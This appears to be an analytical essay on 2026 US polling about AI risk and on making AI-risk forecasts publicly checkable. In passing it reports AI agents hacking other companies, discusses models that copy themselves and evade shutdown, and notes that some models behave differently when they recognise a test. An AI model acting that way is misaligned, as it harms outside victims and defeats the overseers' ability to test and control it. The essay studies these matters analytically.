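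None of these questions is about extinction or loss of control, so concern about those dangers could have grown in early 2026 without changing the answers. The writer may also have had experts and politicians in mind. But a fast rise in public alarm should have shown up at least slightly in Pew's or Annenberg's figures.

### The same questions after July

A change between two polls has to be larger than the margin of error of either one before it means much. Pew's figures for June 2026 have a margin of 1.8 points. If the previous year's poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is:

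*√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points*

The rise from 50% to 52% is within the margin of error. A typical poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of around three points, so a change between two such polls must exceed about four points to be statistically significant. Ordinary polls would therefore miss a national rise of two points, which a little-noticed incident might cause.

Quinnipiac University has the most direct comparison, because it asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% expected more harm, which the pollsters described as little changed from March.

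By then Americans had seen the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's admission of three break-ins and weeks of public alarm. But the question was about daily life, which the incidents barely affected, so a respondent could have become much more afraid of rogue AI agents and still given the same answer as in the spring.

YouGov asked a more relevant question, about concern that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the figures were 45% and 44%. Even if YouGov had interviewed only 300 liberals each time, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise. If three in ten adults are liberals, this rise alone would have added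 almost six points to the national figure.

The two readings in this comparison are three years apart, so some of the rise among liberals could date from 2025 or the spring of 2026. The gap may also hide a change among conservatives. The figure for all Americans had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024. If conservatives had dropped to about the same level, their worry must have risen again to reach 44% in September. It would seem unchanged only because the comparison begins in a year when Americans were unusually worried.

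No published poll from the first half of 2026 uses the same wording. In a YouGov poll early that year, 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but they could have been thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI.

Demand for regulation seems not to have changed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked a similar question in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that two thirds said the federal government was not doing enough, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The polls were run by different organizations and their questions differ slightly, but if the incidents had produced a surge in demand for rules, the figures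 would probably be further apart. One reason may be that most people already wanted rules.

Trust in the parties did shift. In April the same three organisations had found Americans about evenly split over which party they trusted more on AI. By October the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, though about half the public still trusted neither. The same pollsters had recorded President Trump's lowest approval rating, so the shift on AI may have been part of a general loss of trust in Republicans.

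### Why the autumn figures can't be strung together

Several pollsters asked about human extinction for the first time in the autumn, or asked in new words. Politico commissioned one such poll from the research firm Public First, which questioned 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Set beside the other polls of the year, the results look erratic:

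| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

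These numbers differ because the polls asked different questions, not because fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer and then fell sharply within a month. A person who puts the risk at 5% might call it moderate and say she was somewhat concerned, but she would not call extinction likely.

The autumn polls agree much more closely when only the strongest answers are counted. In Politico's poll 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, in Quinnipiac's 38% were very concerned, and in October 33% saw a high risk. About a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously by the autumn. It is unclear whether fewer did in June, because The Argument's 27% comes from a different question and from registered voters rather than all adults.

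In the October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. More people rated this risk as high than any other, including job losses (65%) and extinction, which was well behind. The incidents of 2026 were mostly hacks, so people may have concluded that AI can break into computers without concluding that it may escape control for good. But there is no earlier result for the same question, so about three quarters of Americans may already have seen a high risk of hacking in the spring.

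Even after the attack, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from 16 to 18 September, found the same order, though most Americans worried about both. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected the public to blame bad actors after a disaster in which a terrorist misused AI. In 2026, people still feared misuse more, even though agents had acted without any such person behind them.

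Polls also found high concern about the pace of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When Politico offered only a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause, 31% continued development, and the rest didn't know. These figures can serve as baselines for later polls, but none of them shows a change in opinion.

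Polls from outside the United States are even scarcer. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in worry in Britain and connected it with a week of warnings about AI. British voters have little reason to follow American party leaders, so the rise there suggests that American politics is not the only cause. Extinction by AI had previously been a minor fear in Europe. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, between 9% and 16% in each country included robots or AI, while more than half included nuclear war.

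### How the parties changed places

When Pew began asking in 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI. By June 2025 the difference had vanished, according to a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). An October 2025 online survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. By the autumn of 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried. A YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that they were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious.

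| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| June–July 2026 | AI will affect the country negatively | 41% | 36% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
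| 9–13 October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote instead of by party, so its row is only roughly comparable. The partisan gap also depends on how strong an answer is being counted. In Politico's poll, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the two sides differed mainly in how many saw a significant risk. CBS News concluded from its September poll that views did not closely follow partisanship.

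Still, a gap had opened before July, so the incidents can't have started the reversal. The gap was nine points in YouGov's poll early in the year and five in Annenberg's summer survey, although five points is within the margin of error for groups of that size. The autumn gaps are mostly wider, and the incidents may have widened them.

Republican leaders are probably part of the explanation. When people know little about a subject, they often take their opinion from politicians they trust, which political scientists call following a party cue. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and promoted data centres, while Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, in September proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. A Republican and a Democrat who read the same account of the Hugging Face attack would then have heard opposite advice on how to interpret it.

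The cue was too weak to make Republicans like AI. In October they split almost evenly over whether AI was good or bad for society, and only 49% of Republicans outside Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI. About half of all Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

### Data centres and the November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November were the first national vote after the incidents. Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

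Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That share is far higher than the 6% who named AI among their top two issues in June, but the two figures are hard to compare. Voters in the exit poll were asked directly about data centres, and people readily call something a major factor once a pollster has mentioned it. But voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centre construction, as a group of survey researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

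The same researchers had asked 1,000 Americans in August, a few weeks after the attack, whether they opposed data centres in their communities and why. They found that 65% were opposed. Giving reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, a figure that includes people who just wanted better regulation.

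AI had therefore become a salient issue by November, but mainly because of data centres. A voter can resent a data centre for its noise and water use without having any opinion on whether AI will escape human control. Since opposition had already risen by 12 points before OpenAI's admission, the election result is weak evidence that the incidents mattered to voters.

The number of votes the issue moved is also uncertain. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for a Democrat in the House elections and 25% for a Republican. Some of that difference arises because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting intention after allowing for party, ideology and background, but voters who had turned against Trump may have turned against his data centres as well. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data centre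 in their area, but most of them still voted Republican.

Environmental worries may also have contributed to the party gap on AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. People who dislike AI because of its power stations may be more willing to believe other bad things about it.

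### Whether the incidents changed opinion

The incidents might explain one change in the polls, the higher concern about extinction among liberals. YouGov's headlines in September also described concern as rising quickly in the United States. Job fears and data centres had turned many people against AI before July, and may have made them readier to worry about it, but neither is an obvious reason to worry more about the end of humanity. CBS News did find that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. That could mean that one fear leads to another, or only that some people are pessimistic about AI in general.

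Warnings from inside the industry are a more serious rival explanation. Current and former Anthropic employees said publicly in September that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Politico's pollsters began work the next day. CBS News and YouGov followed within ten days, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents. All these polls measured opinion during or just after the week of the year's most prominent warnings, two months after the attack.

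A poll in August would have been a good test of the attack's effect, because the attack was public and the September warnings had not yet come. The thin evidence from that month suggests the effect was small. Most participants in the focus groups that Engagious held in mid-August had never heard of the attack. Such groups don't represent the country, but if most Americans were equally unaware, the attack can't have changed national opinion much by then.

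The split between liberals and conservatives also suggests that the rise in worry came mainly from the warnings by the heads of AI companies. Engagious found that these warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives, while the attack itself seemed to disturb both. If news of the attack had been the main cause, conservatives should have become more worried too.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the attack or the warnings caused most of the rise in concern. She gives the pattern YouGov found, with concern up sharply among liberals and level among conservatives, a 20% chance if it was the attack and a 50% chance if it was the warnings. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so she should now think it about 71% likely that the warnings mattered more. The two chances should be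 closer together if she suspects that conservatives' concern fell by 2024 and has since recovered, which would make the pattern less clear, or if she thinks Trump's dismissals cancelled out a rise that the attack would otherwise have caused among conservatives.

But the attack and the warnings were not independent. Amodei wrote after the events of July and used them in his argument. Without the attack, journalists might have given the September warnings less space, and readers might have taken them for advertising. The incidents could therefore have changed opinion indirectly, by giving insiders an example to cite and journalists a reason to cover their warnings. This would be an example of the social amplification that Kasperson and colleagues described. We cannot tell from any 2026 poll whether the warnings would have changed opinion without the attack.

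In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which makes the second possibility a little less likely. Some people may believe a company head's warning because it seems to go against his interests, but a public this suspicious probably needed more than his word to be convinced.

The direct effect of the incidents was therefore probably small. Over the six months that included them, Quinnipiac found no clear change in how many Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and demand for regulation stayed about the same. An effect of two or three points on either would have been too small to detect. The effect on fear of extinction could have been larger, and the next wave of Annenberg's panel could help measure it if the researchers add a question about loss of control. They would have no earlier answers to that question for comparison,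 but they do know what more than 1,200 of the same people thought of AI's future just before most of them could have heard of the attack.

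## Making predictions about AI risk publicly checkable

Pollsters could not measure how the attack on Hugging Face changed fears of losing control of AI, because they had not asked about those fears in the same words shortly beforehand. Similarly, unless people who warn about AI write down what they expect, nobody can later tell whether they were right.

### What a forecast has to state

A checkable prediction is a forecast with a date, a probability and a stated test that outsiders can apply. "AI will become dangerous" has none of these. Criminals already use AI to defraud people, so a supporter could call the prediction true today, while a critic could call it false until something worse happens.

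Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 20% chance of a loss-of-control disaster by 2040. He could replace the sentence with two forecasts, one about an early sign and one about the absence of visible harm (the numbers are invented):

| | An early sign appears | No disaster yet |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running for a week after the developer tries to stop it | No AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days |
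| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 30% | 95% |
| What settles it | A published report by the developer, a government agency or an outside evaluator | Official figures for deaths and damage, and a panel named in advance to decide whether AI was the cause |
| What counts against him | No such report by the deadline | A disaster of that size |

He should also say how each result would change his mind about the larger danger. Suppose he promises to lower his 20% to 15% if the early sign fails to appear. His possible changes of mind have to balance, so he must then raise it to about 32% if the sign does appear:

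*0.30 × 0.317 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.20*

Critics who call such warnings unfalsifiable have asked for a commitment of this kind. The forecast of calm is much less useful to them, because a scientist who expects the danger to stay hidden and someone who thinks AI is safe can both honestly predict a quiet two years. If one says 95% and the other 99%, two quiet years would barely favor one view over the other. The forecast of an early sign is a better test because the critic might give that sign only a 3% chance.

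Optimists' predictions need to be equally precise. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's response to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scares of 2025. Some readers would say that the July attack has already proved this wrong, but the sceptic could answer that people often break into companies.

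*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, shows how much a forecast's wording affects how easily it can be checked. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The reviewer marked this "mostly false" but found it hard to judge, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. Another forecast was easier to judge. It gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, and none did.

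### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance therefore scores:

*(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens*

*(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not*

Lower scores are better. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. The 60% forecast about the Millennium Prize problem scored 0.36.

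The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80%, she expects a score of 0.16 from saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). She expects 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100% to get attention or plays the danger down to 60% to avoid looking foolish.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events forecast at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. An average over many questions is better evidence, but only for comparing people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent average by choosing easy ones.

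The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.980, although the second thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, so in base 10 the two forecasters score −3 and −2.

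The most important forecast, whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, can't be scored before then, and nobody would be alive to score it if extinction occurred. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. This gives a score immediately, but it measures agreement with other forecasters, so a group that shared a mistake could score very well. The alternative is to score predictions about earlier events that bear on the later danger.

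### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for such events together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

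Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the median was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants.

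Even that small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could accurately state the other's best arguments.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might change their minds by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe each participant should expect if the event didn't happen.

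They then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. An event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. The formula measures the size of each change with logarithms and weights it by its probability:

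*Rise: 0.28 × log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0080*

*Fall: 0.157 × log(0.157 ÷ 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0027*

*Value of information: 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045*

On the same scale, learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. Learning the answer to the question is therefore worth about 2% as much, which was good by the study's standards.

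Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether leading safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the safety researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

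The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than 20. Most of that change would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if testers found no such abilities, because both sides thought that result more likely.

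Some questions that people often argue about turned out to be useless for testing views of AI risk. The groups disagreed strongly about whether, by 2030, the United States would require AI systems to be tested before release, with the concerned group at 80% and the sceptics at 10%. If it does, the concerned group's median forecast will score 0.04 and the sceptics' 0.81, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.64 and 0.01. The result will show which group understood American politics better, but the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk at all if the requirement were introduced.

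Both groups gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030. This is a well-made forecast about salience, and pollsters can settle it with a question they already ask.

Other questions were also hard to word well. One was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it sought power, and hacking on its own initiative was listed as a qualifying behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI shut the tests down. A concerned participant could say that this settles the question. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI stopped some agents without disabling the underlying model, and that it had set the agents a hacking test. Similarly, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement could not tell how difficult a feat the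 METR question required, since copying a leading model onto new machines might need a team of engineers.

Readers also argued about what the sceptics' refusal to change their minds meant. One comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* called it an extremely strong sign that the case for alarm isn't good enough, since that case had failed to persuade intelligent people whom the researchers had chosen for their forecasting records. But those records come mostly from questions about world politics that are resolved within two years, and nobody has shown that the same people, or any others, can forecast technology over decades.

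### What sceptics would believe after a disaster

A comment below an online essay on warning shots contains a paragraph deleted from the essay. Citing the same study, the paragraph claims that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% even if AI disasters killed 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. If that were right, hardly any incident could persuade them.

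The deleted paragraph attaches the figure to the wrong question. The sceptics' 0.25% was their answer about a single disaster with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. A separate question described two disasters within three years of each other, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. Participants answered it twice:

| If this happens by 2030 | Time spent on the answer | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
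|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two disasters, the second larger | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| Two disasters, the second larger | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |

After an hour's thought, the median sceptic's estimate would rise thirteenfold to 1.3%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. That is a strong response to evidence, although the estimate is still low. The either-or wording may have kept it down, since a very expensive software failure would count even if nobody died. Sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that society would react well to early harm.

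With ten minutes to think, the concerned group's median member would be more worried after the two disasters than before them, but with an hour, less worried. This may be because people who took longer thought about how governments would respond. But the median of eleven people may not mean much, because individual answers varied so widely, with one person at 90% and another at 6%.

Participants may also be wrong about how their own views would change. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of new attention from policymakers. A sceptic who expects to stay calm after a disaster could also be mistaken.

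### Better questions from longer interviews

The same institute also tried to improve the questions themselves. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that were, in that person's view, at least 10% likely and would significantly change their estimate of the chance of extinction. An event could also depend on an earlier one, so the interviews produced branching trees.

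McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers, and eight skilled forecasters judged how informative each would be. They then compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due later, the difference was as large but could have been due to chance.

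The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI followed by an ineffective response, was 6.3% as informative as an oracle. The best popular question was 0.28% as informative. Forecasting websites often choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, such as when a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, but people can follow these questions for years and learn very little about whether AI is dangerous.

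The second-best question from the interviews, an example of a precise warning sign, asked whether AI systems in some country would take away basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030. Freezing assets in a way that affected at least 1% of the population for more than a year would count, as would keeping at least 5% of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election. People can check either criterion without agreeing on what "taking over" means.

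These results come from very few people. Eight people supplied most of the forecasts, and the experts each answered different sets of questions, so each expert result is based on only some of the 21 experts. The superforecasters were also sceptics and the experts were worried, so the study can't show whether forecasting skill or prior opinion led them to prefer different questions. The process took a great deal of work. Some of its products are public, and in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) anyone can forecast extinction by 2100 along with four of the most informative early signs.

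### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

The best-known set of public predictions about AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in April 2025. It describes, in monthly or yearly steps, how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. In early 2026 the group, the AI Futures Project, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

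*AI 2027* cannot be graded with Brier scores, because it tells one story and does not attach a probability to each event. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained the choice to write a detailed scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that details give people specific hypotheses to discuss, even if any one of them is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

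The group compared the pace of AI progress with the scenario's. If AI took twice as long as the scenario said to reach some level, its pace was 50%. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At the 65% pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

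The 65% covers both hits and misses. The group had expected the best score on a well-known programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, not in June as they had forecast.

Several of the grades depended on choices the group made. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group considers computing power less central, so it preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure in its headline. On the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace on its original published graph, which contained an error.

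The largest judgement concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The score there was low mainly because AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. The group told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that it had published the scenario before a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to an outside review on Second Thoughts, the group said it wasn't sure how best to handle such a revision in the calculation.

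Descriptive predictions left even more room for interpretation. The scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die. Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", but a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not provoke. The graders called Grok's case a potential counterexample without deciding whether it was one, though a stricter grader might have marked the prediction wrong.

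None of this suggests bad faith, since the graders published their spreadsheet, reported the alternative figures and chose the less flattering headline. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the group had set the grading rules in April 2025 and had someone else, ideally a critic, do the grading. The group will soon have another chance to do this, because the scenario predicts that the leading company will earn $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion by 2026.

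A good grade would not settle the argument about danger, because the measurable predictions are about capability and money. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what they mean. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company whose founders called the case for doom unfalsifiable. A reader of a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised the harder problem that the scenario also makes claims about whether models share their developers' aims, which nobody can grade until something goes badly wrong.

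### When a warning seems to fail

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company held back the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers welcomed the caution. Others accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping a harmless program from people who wanted to study it. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company calls a new model dangerous.

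OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. It had not predicted that a full release would lead to disaster, but because it gave no probability, critics could treat the announcement as a confident forecast that failed. Suppose it had given a 10% chance of a documented large-scale disinformation campaign using GPT-2 within six months of release. When none appeared, that forecast would have scored 0.01, and the company could have defended both the forecast and the delay.

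OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model also made its warning harder to test, just as repairs made it hard to tell whether the Y2K bug had been serious. In August 2019, two computer science graduates released their own version of the full model. This unintentionally provided a rough test of what would happen without the delay, much as countries that had prepared little for Y2K showed what happened without repairs. No wave of misuse followed, which is some evidence that the danger was small, though few people used their copy and OpenAI released its own less than three months later.

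Warnings about extinction could fail on a larger scale. In 2023, when such warnings had suddenly become common, a researcher who shared the concern worried that they had gained attention too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would enjoy AI's benefits, see only moderate harm, and by 2028 remember the alarm as silly. The danger might then arrive just as politicians had become embarrassed to discuss it. The researcher advised people to say plainly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive.

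One reader doubted this, because AI would keep doing impressive things and few people would dismiss it after only one decade. Another replied that the public would stop listening precisely because the systems were impressive and seemed harmless. So far the first reader seems closer to right. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and leading companies now disclose the kind of incident that people were warning about. The test the researcher proposed still has more than a year to run.

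The period covered by Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet ends by September 2027 at the latest. If nothing happens by then, many people will call the warning a false alarm, and Amodei could reply that he only wrote "could". If he had written "5%", readers would have known in advance that he expected a year without a takeover.

Forecasters who attach probabilities to their warnings can still be blamed for false alarms. Someone who issues ten separate warnings at 10% each should expect about nine of them not to come true, and newspapers may report all nine as failures. Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that people make better use of warnings that include a probability. Studies of tornadoes and hurricanes disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust, so a forecaster who expects most of their warnings not to come true has good reason to publish a complete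 list, failures included, before a critic compiles one.

### Making hidden evidence public

The public can check a forecast about AI risk only if it can see the evidence that would settle it. Most early signs of loss of control would appear inside AI companies, which can decide what to publish. Outside evaluation, incident reporting, and responses that companies or governments agree on in advance could make more of that evidence public.

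An outside evaluator can test a model for specific abilities, such as copying itself or evading shutdown, and publish the result. Such tests can reveal a danger that has stayed hidden because the model has had no opportunity to show it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants would find a positive result slightly reassuring, because it would show that the tests worked.

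How informative a clean test result is depends on how often the test catches a real problem. If a model has a 25% chance of having a dangerous ability and the test never gives a false positive, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3% when the test detects the ability 90% of the time, but only to about 14% when it detects it half the time. Since some models behave differently when they recognise a test, evaluators should measure and publish this detection rate, for example by testing models in which someone has deliberately planted the problem. They also need enough access to the model and a contract that lets them publish unfavourable results.

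Incident reporting covers what happens outside tests. OpenAI's public list of 19 cases is useful, but it omits how many hours of agent activity produced them. Anthropic's search is easier to interpret because the company also published the total number of test runs. If companies reported the number of incidents and the amount of activity behind them every quarter, using the same definitions, outsiders could begin to distinguish worse behaviour from more thorough searching. A reporting deadline would also help, given how long Australia waited to hear about the Medicare access.

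The consequences of reporting incidents can also discourage companies from being honest about them. A company that searches its records carefully will look worse than one that doesn't, and California's lawsuit uses cases that OpenAI reported to the attorney general. A company could make a forecast that "reported incidents will double" come true or false by changing how hard it looks. Forecasts about severe cases with outside victims are harder to manipulate, since the victim may report them, as Hugging Face did.

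Evidence has little effect if everyone can argue afterwards about what it means. Governments and companies could reduce such arguments by agreeing beforehand how they will respond to particular findings, which is what Grace meant when she noted that people had to build fire alarms. For example, a developer could agree to stop training a model if an outside evaluator finds that it can evade shutdown, and to resume only after the same evaluator has confirmed a fix. Campaigners could also describe a demonstration in detail to individual sceptics and ask what they would do if it succeeded.

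General promises are hard to check. Amodei once said that he would support much stronger regulation given stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, but he didn't specify what evidence would be enough. Two people could read his statement after the July attack and disagree about whether the attack was enough. A precise trigger is easier to check, but a company under pressure may rewrite its rules when the trigger is close. A law, or an agreement signed by several rivals, would be harder to drop. People could also choose the wrong trigger and watch for a model that copies itself while the serious trouble begins somewhere else.

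### Whether a good record persuades anyone

People who publish forecasts often hope that accurate predictions will make others listen to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the following five years. It jokes that he got everything right, then lists what he missed. For example, he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. In their own announcement, Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions have held up well and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting contest run by RAND, an American research organisation.

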